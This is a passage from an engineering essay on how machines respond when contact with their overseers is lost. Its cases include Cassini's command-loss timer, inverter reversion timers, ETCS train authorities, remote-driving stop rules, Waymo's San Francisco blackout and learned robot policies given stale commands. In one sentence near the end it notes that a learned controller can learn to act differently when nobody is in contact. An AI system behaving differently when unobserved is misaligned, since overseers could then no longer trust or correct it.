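Cassini, the spacecraft NASA sent to Saturn in 1997, worked mostly from stored commands. Its operators uploaded a sequence covering 8 to 10 weeks of activity, and the onboard computer carried it out. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes the timer that could cut such a sequence short. The timer counted down once a second from a starting value of several days, and any command from Earth reset it. Because the commands served as the heartbeat, the operators had to send one every few days even if they wanted no change.

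When the timer reached zero, the software treated the silence as a failure to receive commands and began a fixed series of steps:

1. It switched to a spare oscillator and put the spacecraft in safe mode. This ended the running sequence, turned off non-essential equipment and pointed the main antenna at the Sun.
2. It waited 15 hours, so that the operators could try to make contact with the spacecraft in this known state.
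3. It started swapping radio components for their spares, and waited five to seven hours after each group of changes.
4. After about 5 days and 20 hours, it switched to the backup computer, which went through the same series.

The cycle repeated until a command got through. The timer then reset, and the spacecraft kept the configuration that had worked. Each pause lasted at least two round trips of the radio signal, about three hours each at Saturn, because a shorter pause could have ended before the operators' reply arrived.

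The pumping station's plan relies on a technician eventually repairing the mast. Nobody could visit Cassini, so after a period of holding, its software had to search for a working link itself. Holding for longer might also have been useless because the last order itself could have broken the link. Morgan's list of possible causes includes an error in an uploaded sequence that turns off the radio, and a spacecraft that kept following that order would stay silent for good.

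JPL normally designs its automatic responses to disable themselves after their final step, so that a false alarm can't keep them running indefinitely. Morgan names the command-loss response as the exception. Engineers also have the software put completing an event on time ahead of the spacecraft's safety when the event offers only one chance, such as an encounter with a moon.

Cassini went into safe mode six times between launch and Morgan's 2011 account. The causes were operator errors, cosmic rays, an over-sensitive setting and a misaligned star sensor. The command-loss timer did not start the response in any of the six cases, so its countdown of several days evidently produced few or no false alarms. These cases don't show whether the long series of swaps would have recovered a spacecraft that had really lost its receiver.

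### Solar inverters and the grid

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. Utilities sometimes need to reduce inverters' output, for example when strong midday sun could overload a local line. IEEE 1547-2018, the main US standard for connecting such equipment, includes a function that limits an inverter's maximum power. SunSpec Alliance's *SunSpec Modbus IEEE 1547-2018 Profile Specification and Implementation Guide* (2024) assigns this and the standard's other functions to particular sets of data in the inverter's memory, so that equipment from different makers can exchange the same orders.

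A companion document, SunSpec Alliance's *SunSpec DER Information Model Specification* (2025), contains the expiry rule for distributed energy resources (DERs), which include small generators and batteries. A reversion timer limits how long a function may run on a particular group of settings. Suppose a utility limits an inverter to 40 percent of its rated power, with a timeout of 30 minutes and an alternate limit of 70 percent. Each update from the utility restarts the 30-minute timer. If the last update arrives at 12:05 and the link fails at 12:10, the inverter keeps the 40 percent limit until 12:35 and then switches to 70 percent. The timer then stops, and the 70 percent limit stays until someone changes it. A timeout of zero disables the timer, so the inverter keeps its last setting indefinitely.

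This timer measures the age of the command, not the state of the link, so it would also run out if the link were fine but the utility's software had stopped renewing the order. The engineer doesn't have to decide how many missed messages count as a failure, but the overseer has to keep renewing every order that should last.

The choice of alternate setting can matter more than the timeout. SMA, a German manufacturer, has a separate power limit for when an inverter loses contact with the device that controls it. According to SMA's *Setting the Active Power Limitation in case of PV System Control Failure*, the default is 100 percent, so the inverter still feeds as much power as permitted into the grid. That protects the owner's income. On a line close to overload, however, it would remove the limit just when the utility could no longer restore it, and a shared communications failure could do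 this at every house on the street.

The Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group's *CSIP Implementation Guide* (2018) lets California's utilities send events, each with a start time, a duration and a value, and requires room for at least 24 of them per inverter. A default setting applies when no event is active. If communications fail, the inverter must complete any scheduled event and then revert to its default settings, or to others that the site's host or contracts specify. An inverter halfway through a two-hour limit would finish the two hours. The rule also seems to cover events that are in memory but haven't started yet.

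Inverters that communicate directly with the utility also initiate contact with the server every 10 minutes, unless the utility sets another interval. This usually makes it possible to distinguish a fault from a period with no new commands, because a request that gets no reply indicates a fault.

An expiry rule works only if overseers set real limits, and the guide gives utilities a way around them. A utility gets status reports about events but not about default settings, so if it wants confirmation of an open-ended change, the guide suggests sending an event with an effectively infinite duration. An inverter that must complete its event before reverting would then hold that order for as long as the link was down. Changes to the default have no end date either, so the inverter may revert to a value that was meant to be temporary. SunSpec Alliance's *IEEE 2030.5 CSIP Sub-Profiles Library*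 (2026) notes that the guide is under revision by an IEEE working group, which is making the profile more general than its original Californian version.

### Trains and the end of authority

The European Train Control System (ETCS) limits orders mainly by distance. On lines where it works by radio, a control centre called the radio block centre sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel over a particular stretch of track. The stretch finishes at the end of authority, which ETF's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019) defines as the location to which the train may move and where its target speed is zero. Each movement authority therefore includes an order to stop. The onboard computer uses the train's position and braking ability to apply the brakes if the driver doesn't slow down in time.

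Suppose the radio fails when a train is travelling at 160 kilometres an hour with 6 kilometres of authority left. If it brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared, it needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop, so it can run at full speed for another 4.6 kilometres, or 103 seconds, and then brake for about a minute. If the link returns before braking starts, the centre can extend the authority and the train need not slow down.

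Distance is a better limit than time for a train because the danger depends on where the train is. The signalling system has reserved the track up to the end of authority, so a train that takes twice as long to get there is no more likely to collide.

Time limits still have two uses in ETCS. The first is to free track that a train hasn't used. ERA's *Section timer*, an entry in the EU rail agency's glossary, describes a timer for each section of an authority. When it runs out, the train loses that section and its authority becomes shorter. The centre can then know, without hearing from the train, that the train no longer has permission to enter. To be safe, the centre must wait a little longer than the train's timer before giving the section to another train, because the centre's message may have reached the first train late.

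The other time limit concerns the radio. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* defines it as the longest time a train can go without a safe message from the radio block centre before it reacts. The railway chooses the reaction, which may be an emergency stop, ordinary braking or nothing. If it chooses nothing, a train whose radio has failed continues to the end of its authority and stops there. An earlier stop makes sense when the centre may need to revoke an authority, for instance because a landslide has blocked track that was clear when the authority was issued. Otherwise, the train could reach the blockage before its authority ends.

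### Weapons and targets already chosen

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, limits what some weapons may attack after they lose contact. It was first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its rule for lost communications covers semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, meaning weapons that engage only targets a human operator has selected. If communications degrade or fail, the weapon may continue attacking a target that an authorised operator had already selected, but it must not choose and engage a new one.

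That rule sets no time limit, and an order to strike a selected target can become outdated within minutes if a school bus stops beside it. The protection comes from a separate requirement that weapon systems complete an engagement within a period consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else end it or get further input from the operator. The 2023 version adds a limit on geographic area. The directive gives no number of minutes or kilometres, so the strength of these limits depends on what the commander specifies for each use. During an outage, the operator can't provide further input, so a system that can't complete the engagement within the limits must end it.

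The lost-communications rule doesn't cover weapons that the directive classifies as autonomous, which can select targets without further human involvement. The limits on time and area matter more for these weapons, because no human has already narrowed what they may do by choosing a target.

### Sending the next actions in advance

Cassini's weeks of stored commands and the inverter's 24 events are both lists of future orders. The packets of planned inputs described earlier apply the same idea to individual motor commands, many times a second. *Stability-Aware Joint Communication and Control* (Vijithasena, Scaciota and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that also handles missing measurements. At every step, the controller takes the latest measurement from the plant, or predicts the plant's state if no measurement has arrived. It then uses a model of the plant to plan actions for the next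 N_c steps, and the actuator stores them. If the last successful message came at step t′, the actuator at step t applies the action planned at t′ for that step. The actuator has a planned action to apply as long as t − t′ is less than N_c.

An actuator following a stored plan doesn't check the result, so it can't correct for unexpected disturbances. In the earlier system, where a deviation grows by 20 percent per step, a gust that adds 1 unit just after the link fails produces an error of 2.5 units after five steps and 6.2 after ten. Doubling the plan's length gives the actuator more actions to follow but doesn't make the later ones more accurate. In a plant that settles by itself, the same error would fade and a long plan could remain useful.

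Vijithasena and colleagues use a neural network to learn the model of the plant, so any errors in the learned model also affect the plan. Their two test systems, a pole balancing on a cart and a double pendulum connected by a spring, are hard to stabilise. A pumping station can use the idea more easily. If the control room sends tomorrow's target levels instead of pump speeds, the local loop can still correct for extra demand on a hot afternoon, when many people water their gardens.

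### When the link comes back

Suppose the station's radio fails at noon. During the afternoon, an operator who hasn't noticed sets the target to 4.5 metres, changes it to 4.2, and orders a ten-minute flush through the drain. The server queues all three commands. When the radio recovers at midnight, they arrive within a second of each other, and the drain opens for a flush that nobody wants any more.

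The controller needs a way to recognise these orders as old. Purves and Liò list time stamps and sequence numbers among the standard tools for detecting stale or out-of-order messages. A sequence number shows that 4.2 replaced 4.5, but only a time stamp or an expiry time shows that the flush is 11 hours late. That check requires an accurate clock, so the controller should synchronise its clock before it accepts any orders. The control room can help by emptying its queue when it detects the failure.

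When two commands of equal priority conflict, the CSIP guide recommends that the inverter follow the one it received more recently. Read literally, this rule would favour an old order that had spent hours in a queue over a newer one that arrived first. It is safer to follow the order the utility issued most recently.

A link may also return for a few seconds and fail again halfway through an update. The SunSpec Alliance's specification deals with this for the curves that govern an inverter's response to voltage. The inverter stores the new curve separately in memory and keeps using the old one until it has accepted the replacement, so a failed update doesn't interrupt the old curve.

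Before sending new orders, the overseers need to know what happened while they were out of contact. In Morgan's account of JPL practice, the spacecraft should send enough information to reconstruct the order in which its automatic responses ran. A pumping station should likewise report whether it held or reverted, when it did so, and whether any local protection tripped. Reading back the setpoint may not be enough. In SunSpec's scheme, an inverter can store a limit of 90 percent without applying it if a separate "enable" field is off.

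Reconnecting can also jolt the pump. Suppose the station reverted to a target of 3.5 metres during the outage and the water is now at that level, but the control room's screen still shows 4. If the server sends 4 immediately, the error e in the feedback formula jumps from 0 to 0.5 metres. With a K_P of 40 percentage points of pump speed per metre, the pump speeds up by 20 points at once and may send a pressure surge down the pipe. The server should instead start from the current target of 3.5 and raise it gradually, perhaps by 0.1 metres every ten minutes.

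If a different controller takes over the pump when the link returns, matching the setpoint isn't sufficient, because the new controller's integral term may start from the wrong value. The engineer can have it start with

∫ e dt = (u_now − K_P · e) / K_I

where u_now is the present pump speed. Leaving aside the derivative term, the new controller's first output is then exactly u_now, and it makes its corrections from there. A supervisory controller with an integral term of its own should also freeze that term during the outage. Otherwise it will accumulate hours of error that its commands had no chance to correct, and then act on all of it at once.

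Finally, the engineer has to decide whether a restored link is enough for the machine to resume what it was doing. A station that held its setpoint has nothing to resume, but many designers require a fresh order for a machine that stopped or changed course. *Failsafe Mechanism Design of Multicopters Based on Supervisory Control Theory* (Quan, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) sets out rules for a drone that loses its pilot's radio signal. If its sensors and motors are healthy, it returns to base, and otherwise it lands. When the signal comes back, the drone continues to return or land until the pilot switches it to normal flight, because the signal alone doesn't show whether the pilot still wants the flight. It may break off a landing only if its motors, navigation system, battery and radio link are all in order. By contrast, when a failed GPS receiver or compass recovers, the drone goes back to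 its better hovering mode by itself, since it has regained an ability it had lost.

The rule also works well when a link keeps cutting in and out. Because a pump waits for an order before restarting, it stops only once. If it restarted at every reconnection, it might start and stop dozens of times in a night, with a pressure surge each time.

Waiting for operators carries risk, however, and on Cassini that risk grew during the mission. JPL's software doesn't restart an ordinary sequence after a fault has cancelled it, and operators originally had two weeks to diagnose a problem and restart the sequence themselves. Once Cassini was orbiting Saturn, it needed three course corrections per orbit, and a two-week pause could have taken it off its planned route. The engineers still required a new order from the operators, but made it faster to give. They added a response that switched to the high-gain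 antenna one hour after safe mode began, which let Cassini send data at 1,896 bits per second instead of 5.

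## The hazards of stopping: remote driving and robotaxis

A car may stop in a traffic lane with a lorry close behind it. A needless shutdown can cause an accident in a process plant, but a needless stop on a public road also endangers people who have nothing to do with the car. Designers often choose stopping anyway, because a car that keeps moving without a competent driver can kill someone within seconds.

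In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates a car over a mobile network while watching the road on screens, so the car has no driver if the link fails. In remote assistance, the car drives itself, and a person responds to its requests for guidance or suggests a way round an obstacle. If that link fails, the car loses only this advice.

### Braking when the remote driver is cut off

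A remote driver sends direct commands, such as a steering angle and a brake pressure. A car that held its last command after losing its link would be like the fired heater whose fuel valves stayed open. At 50 kilometres an hour, it would travel 14 metres every second with its steering fixed.

Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, reject letting the vehicle drive on because nobody is performing the driving task any more. They also reject ordinary driver assistance as a substitute. Automatic emergency braking only reduces the harm from an imminent crash, and lane-keeping systems need a person to supervise them. That leaves braking to a standstill, which many remote-driving projects have adopted. Brettin and colleagues simulated it, and the figures below come from the revised version of their paper.

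The start scenes came from drone recordings of a straight city street with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. Each of the roughly 186,000 scenes was a video frame in which a car or van was following another vehicle, with no pedestrian or cyclist between them. In every scene, the vehicle in front represents the remotely driven car and loses its link at the first instant. It then brakes either firmly, at 3.41 metres per second squared, or moderately, at half that rate.

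The simulation uses two models of the driver behind. The "sudden braking" driver does nothing until the reaction time has passed and then brakes at a constant 3.41 metres per second squared. The other follows the intelligent driver model, a formula from research on traffic flow:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front, s* the desired gap, and a the maximum acceleration. As s shrinks below s*, the last term grows and the driver brakes. The simulation delays this response by the reaction time and limits braking to 3.41 metres per second squared. This driver brakes gradually, so hits the car in front more often than one who brakes as hard as the model allows.

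| Reaction time | Firm stop, sudden braking | Firm stop, intelligent driver | Moderate stop, sudden braking | Moderate stop, intelligent driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 47% | 6% | 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 73% | 19% | 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 86% | 37% | 83% |

(Share of start scenes that end in a collision.)

With a 2-second reaction time, a firm stop ends in a collision in 49 or 73 percent of scenes, depending on the model, and a moderate stop in 19 or 35 percent. The sudden-braking figures deserve more weight because the paper may have used a non-standard version of the intelligent driver model. In the standard version, the desired gap, s*, depends on how fast the actual gap is closing, but the paper's parameter list gives it as a fixed 5 metres. This may be only an error in the write-up.

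Gentler braking greatly reduces the gap that a following car needs. If two cars travel at the same speed v and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of at least v·τ, where τ is its driver's reaction time. At 50 kilometres an hour and a reaction time of 2 seconds, that is 28 metres, and many city drivers follow more closely. If the car in front brakes at only half the rate b of the car behind, the minimum gap falls to b·τ²/2, or about 7 metres. But the remotely driven car then takes 57 metres to stop instead of 28, with no one watching the road ahead.

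These percentages are shares of start scenes, not crash frequencies. Consecutive frames show the same two vehicles in almost the same positions, so one tailgater can supply many scenes. The simulation leaves out how often links fail and how often someone is following closely when they do. It covers only one street and gives the car behind no automatic emergency braking. The reaction times of 2 and 2.5 seconds come from American sources and are meant to cover slow drivers too. With a reaction time of 1 second, a firm stop causes a collision in fewer than one scene in ten.

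Brettin and colleagues reply to part of this. Drivers can often see a reason the car ahead might brake, such as a red light or a child near the kerb, but they get no such warning of a lost connection. Brettin and colleagues conclude that braking when the connection is lost would add to the collisions that already happen. That is plausible, although they did not simulate ordinary hard stops for comparison. The harm could also be serious. The vehicle behind may be a lorry, and even if the remotely driven car is empty, the impact can injure the lorry's driver or push the car onto a pavement. The study is a good reason to require a company to justify immediate braking, but the company can't use it to predict how many crashes to expect.

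### The free corridor

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed a way for the remote driver to prepare the stop. The driver's screen shows the path the car would follow if the link failed at that moment, and the driver has to keep this "free corridor" clear. If the link does fail, the car follows the path and brakes to a stop before its end. A train's movement authority is similar, since it already includes an order to stop.

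Unlike a railway, which reserves the track up to that point, a road stays open to others, so a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van after the link has failed. Brettin and colleagues point out that the length of the corridor is also a problem. In a busy street, the remote driver might have to drive very slowly to keep a long corridor clear, and roadworks or badly parked cars could make keeping it clear impossible. A short corridor forces the car to brake hard, which brings back the danger from behind. The corridor protects only what is in front of the car, and it works only if the car can steer along the path by itself.

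Some of the same researchers have since suggested limiting where people may drive remotely. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) considers a self-driving car that reaches roadworks it can't handle and calls a remote driver. If the link fails halfway through, the car has only its own software, which wasn't designed for those conditions. The car might hit a worker or brake at full force. Companies mostly decide where to allow remote driving based on network quality, but no network is reliable enough to rule out a lost link.

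They propose allowing remote driving only where the car could bring itself to an acceptable stop without help, using a system built for that purpose. This system would only have to find a reasonable place to stop among the roadworks, which is easier than driving through them. Even so, the rule would exclude some of the places where a remote driver is most useful.

### What German and British texts require

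Germany has had specific rules for remotely driven vehicles since 1 December 2025, when the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) from the transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Verkehr) came into force. The regulation runs until the end of November 2030. It requires a vehicle to detect by itself the loss of a necessary data connection. The vehicle must then be able to reach a "minimal-risk state" without help and without endangering other road users. The regulation defines this state as a standstill in the safest possible place, with due regard for traffic and with the hazard lights on. The system that brings the vehicle to this state must be functionally distinct from its emergency braking.

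This requirement seems to demand more than braking in lane. But Brettin and colleagues note that the regulation doesn't specify what the stopping system must be able to do. It also lets the system use driving functions below the level that German law calls highly automated. Brettin and colleagues think that functions that need human supervision can't meet the requirement, so a manufacturer might use only permitted technology and still fail to comply.

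Other parts of the regulation apply before the link is lost. The total delay, from camera to screen and from the remote driver's controls back to the car, should not exceed 0.2 seconds. If it rises to 0.25, the remote driver must slow from 50 kilometres an hour to 40, so that the car still travels no more than 2.8 metres during the delay. The control station must also check that the remote driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves the seat, the car must enter the minimal-risk state even though the link is working. This covers a failure that an ordinary heartbeat would miss. After such a stop, remote driving may resume only when someone has identified and fixed the cause.

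The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), which is non-binding advice to the British government, describes several ways a car could respond to losing contact with its remote driver. The simplest is to brake on its current course, which on a bend could take it into oncoming traffic. A better response is to follow its lane while it stops, but another vehicle may hit it from behind. A more capable car drives on to a suitable place and pulls in at the side. The Law Commission recommended that each operator submit a safety case, a structured argument that the operation is safe, and that this cover what the car does if communication fails. It did not prescribe a particular response, so a slow delivery pod might need only brakes, while a lorry on a motorway would need much more.

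Several organisations told the Law Commission that the car would need to be able to find a stopping place. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, said that such a system would in effect be an automated driving system. The British Motorcyclists Federation said that a car fit for remote driving on every kind of road would have to be almost completely autonomous. This weakens the case for remote driving as a cheap substitute for automation, because a car can safely lose contact with its driver only to the extent that it can drive itself. Britain's wider rules for self-driving vehicles are not yet in place. TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* gives the second half of 2027 as the target.

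### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The German phrase resembles "minimal risk condition", a term that engineers use worldwide. SAE International, an engineering association, defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a person or an automated system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Under this definition, stopping must lower the risk, but there is no limit on how much risk may remain, so people disagree about whether a car stopped in a live lane is in a minimal risk condition.

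Brettin and colleagues (2026) say that a car which stops without analysing its surroundings may happen to reach a minimal risk condition, but that any other manoeuvre might do so too. They reserve the name "minimal risk manoeuvre" for one in which the system considers its surroundings and aims for lower risk. They also note that SAE gives stopping in lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition. Even after a proper minimal risk manoeuvre, the stopped car may pose more risk than society accepts, because on this view "minimal" means only the best the car could do.

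In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith reports that he has pushed for four years to add to the definition a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. The definition affects how companies may classify their cars. A level 4 system must handle its own failures, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that simply pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not. He adds that SAE may rename the term to "mitigated risk condition". The new name would imply less, but it wouldn't set the minimum standard.

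Some official rules accept a stop in lane. The Law Commission cites a United Nations regulation on steering systems under which a car whose driver has become unresponsive should steer to a "target stop area". This may be the hard shoulder, the roadside or the lane the car is already in. A strict floor would therefore have to allow for roads with nowhere better to stop. *Automated vehicles* (2026) would instead keep a car off any road where an emergency stop would leave it at unacceptable risk, even if the car can drive that road perfectly well.

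Reports from cities show why the definition matters. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public accounts of self-driving cars that caused trouble, many of them by stopping. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a car there reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. The collection draws on news reports, hearings and court papers, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. Few of its cases have been shown to result from a lost link.

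### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator there, had 829 cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for a reply.

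Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and sent the cars to park or return to their depots.

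The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, nearly two per car. The car drove on by itself after over 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo disputes that the total measures its effect on traffic. The figure includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, and some that needed no help to move again. The objection is reasonable, but the total also leaves out how long each stop lasted, so a two-minute wait in a queue counts the same as blocking a junction for forty minutes.

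*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, reports 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on its way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building.

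SFMTA cautions that these records probably missed many incidents, because city staff made them while handling an emergency, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The city's emergency line took about 40 percent more calls than average that day. Incidents rose sevenfold, a much larger increase, though some of it may reflect people paying more attention to stranded robotaxis. The ambulance delay is stronger evidence than either total because the city can link it to a particular car.

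Waymo's cars had to wait because there weren't enough overseers to answer their questions. The link still carried questions and answers, so a watchdog timer on it would not have run out, however short its timeout. The city's dispatchers also had to wait when they called Waymo's special line for emergency services. They made 31 calls between about 3 and 8 pm, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One staff member stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

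Soon after the event, Smith suggested overload as one of several explanations. He noted that sorting and assigning requests poorly can lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also suggested that assistants might have replied but the cars had rejected their suggestions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following days, supports the overload explanation. It reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

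A simple model shows how quickly such a backlog can immobilise a fleet. Its numbers are invented. Suppose that N cars each drive for T minutes between questions and stop until they get an answer, and that the assistants can answer C questions a minute. If N/T is greater than C, stopped cars accumulate until the number still driving falls to C·T, so that

stopped cars = N − C·T

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and its remote assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car requests help once an hour, or about 13 requests a minute across the fleet, and few cars have to wait. In a blackout each car requests help after every 10 minutes of driving. Only 200 cars can then be moving at any one time, while the other 600 wait an average of half an hour for an answer. San Francisco's stoppage was much milder, but the same threshold applies: long queues form once requests arrive faster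 than the assistants can answer them. A fleet can therefore seem to have plenty of assistants every day until an event makes all its cars request help at once.

By the same formula, the company can solve the problem by quadrupling its staff or by having the cars send a quarter as many requests. Waymo chose to reduce requests. It says it can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests about dark signals. It has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in such requests. The blackout marking works like an order sent in advance, because the overseers supply the information once, while they still have time, and no longer have to repeat it at every junction.

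The remedy removes a human check each time a car skips a question. Whether this matters depends on how often an assistant would have told the car not to go, and neither of Waymo's accounts of the blackout includes that figure. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually manage a dark signal, although assistants had confirmed some of them. If so, many of the stops happened because a rule made cars wait at signals they could have handled. A remotely driven car, by contrast, has to stop when it loses contact because it can't drive itself. In both cases the right response to silence depends on what the controller can do competently alone, and a company has to test that in advance.

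### When a whole fleet stops together

The cars in a fleet usually run the same software and rely on the same servers and remote staff, so one cause can stop many of them at once. Suppose each of 100 cars stops for one minute a day. If the stops are independent, more than one or two cars will almost never be stopped at the same time. If a shared server failure causes the stops, all 100 cars stop in the same minute. The average time stopped per car is the same in both cases, so a company that reports only that average would not reveal the difference.

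Clusters of stopped robotaxis have already blocked streets. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 case in which around 10 robotaxis stopped together on the narrow streets of North Beach, San Francisco, and could not clear the road. In a much larger stoppage on 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu halted in Wuhan, China. The number of cars suggests a shared cause, but not necessarily a lost connection. A faulty server, a software error or a central order to stop could have had the same effect while every radio link was working. The Wuhan stoppage therefore shows how many robotaxis can stop at once, but it is not evidence of how they respond to a lost link.

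Stopped robotaxis can also block each other, as Smith noticed in pictures from the San Francisco blackout. Someone then has to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate case. The jam also slows the crews who come to retrieve the cars. Simultaneous stops are therefore worse than the same number spread over a month, just as the town suffers more when a hundred pumping stations stop on the same night.

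Withdrawing a fleet also takes time. The city received the most reports about the cars between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. Pulling over and parking works only while the streets still have room, so a company needs to decide to withdraw early. By the time the assistants have a long queue, many cars are already stopped in the road and cannot go and park until an assistant responds.

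SFMTA asked California's regulators to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans and test them with exercises, under requirements that grow in proportion to fleet size. Proportional requirements may be too lenient, because the number of stopped cars can grow faster than the fleet. In the model of the overloaded assistants, 200 cars can keep moving during the blackout regardless of fleet size. A fleet of 400 would have 200 cars stopped in the road, and a fleet of 800 with the same staff would have 600.

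## How a learned controller behaves differently from fixed logic on an old command

Suppose the water company replaces the feedback formula at its pumping station with a trained policy, a neural network that takes the water level, the target, the time of day and recent demand, and outputs a pump speed. The company trained it on several years of the station's records, during which the operators raised the target to 4 metres every morning, just before the breakfast peak, and lowered it to 3.5 metres every evening. Then the radio fails at 8 one morning, and at 2 the next morning the target is still 4 metres.

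The time of day would make no difference to the formula. But the policy has never received a target of 4 at 2 in the morning. In the records, a 4 always came just before a surge in demand. The policy may have learned to bring the water to whatever target it receives, or it may have learned to pump hard whenever it receives a 4. Both fit the records equally well, so the company may not find out which one the policy learned until a night like this.

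An old command can therefore put a learned controller in a situation that its training never covered. An engineer can calculate how a fixed feedback loop will behave during an outage, but has to discover most of what a learned controller will do by testing it. Unlike fixed logic, a learned controller can also learn during training to act differently when nobody is in contact.

### Situations that training never covered

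Few experiments cut a learned controller off from its overseer, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which something other than the command was old. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, surveys controllers that learn by trial and error from rewards and have to cope with late observations, late actions or late messages between agents. The survey has no separate category for a late or missing command from an overseer.

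Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026), in *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, came closest to testing an old command. They controlled a simulated robot arm with two neural networks. A large vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, reads the instruction and a camera image and condenses them into a block of numbers. A small, fast network moves the arm, using the latest block and its own camera images. Because the large model is slow, the fast network always works from a somewhat outdated block, as a field controller does with a setpoint from a distant control room. In the experiment, only the block was old, and the fast network's camera images were current.

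Dey and colleagues trained the fast network on live images paired with earlier output from the large model. They varied the age of that output and gave the age to the network as an input. They then tested the network with the large model refreshing its output at different rates.

| Age of output in training | In step | 5 per second | 2.5 per second | 1 per second | 1 every 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
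| Always fresh | 81.8% | 63.0% | 23.5% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Up to 8 steps | 79.5% | 81.5% | 56.8% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Up to 40 steps | 85.2% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Up to 80 steps | 81.0% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

(Share of 500 attempts that succeeded, by how often the large model refreshed its output.)

The network that trained only on fresh output failed almost completely when the output was up to two seconds old, even though it had a live view of the table. How well a network handled old output depended closely on the range of ages it had trained on. The benchmark normally runs at 20 control steps a second, so refreshes are 4 steps apart at five a second, 8 steps apart at 2.5 a second and 20 steps apart at one a second. Training on ages up to 8 steps was enough for 4-step gaps, partly enough for 8-step gaps and nearly useless for 20-step gaps. Wider training did not clearly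 hurt performance on fresh output, where chance could explain the differences.

This is good evidence that a policy can learn to work with old guidance, at least for guidance of the ages used in training. But the longest gap in the test was two seconds, and a failed radio mast can leave a command in force for days. An old interpretation of the scene was also usually still correct, because the instruction never changed and the objects mostly stayed where they were. In a separate test, Dey and colleagues moved the object 5 centimetres sideways just before the gripper reached it. Their policy succeeded in 51.5 percent of attempts, compared with 9.5 percent for a conventional policy that runs its two networks one after the other.

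*HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests old observations instead. It mainly studies robot policies whose camera has moved since training, and its remedy is software that redraws the image from the original viewpoint. In one test, the policies received camera images and joint positions from 0.25 seconds earlier. Success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points for unmodified policies and by 38 to 70 for policies with the redrawn images. A policy that plans from an outdated arm position repeats a movement the arm has already made. A feedback loop with a late measurement has similar trouble, so this result doesn't count against learned controllers in particular.

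Lyu and colleagues also tried having the arm hold its pose for 0.25 seconds after each request to the policy for new actions, before carrying them out. The wait changed success rates by between −3.7 and +1.2 percentage points on the two main sets of tasks. One policy succeeded in 78.3 percent of long tasks with no delay, 77.3 percent when the arm waited, and 26.5 percent when it acted on old images.

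Lyu and colleagues call the waiting condition "hold", but the arm stopped briefly each time instead of repeating its last command. They tested it only on policies with the redrawn images. Stopping also did less harm in this test than it would for a car in traffic, because objects on a table mostly stay put and the waiting steps didn't count towards the time limit.

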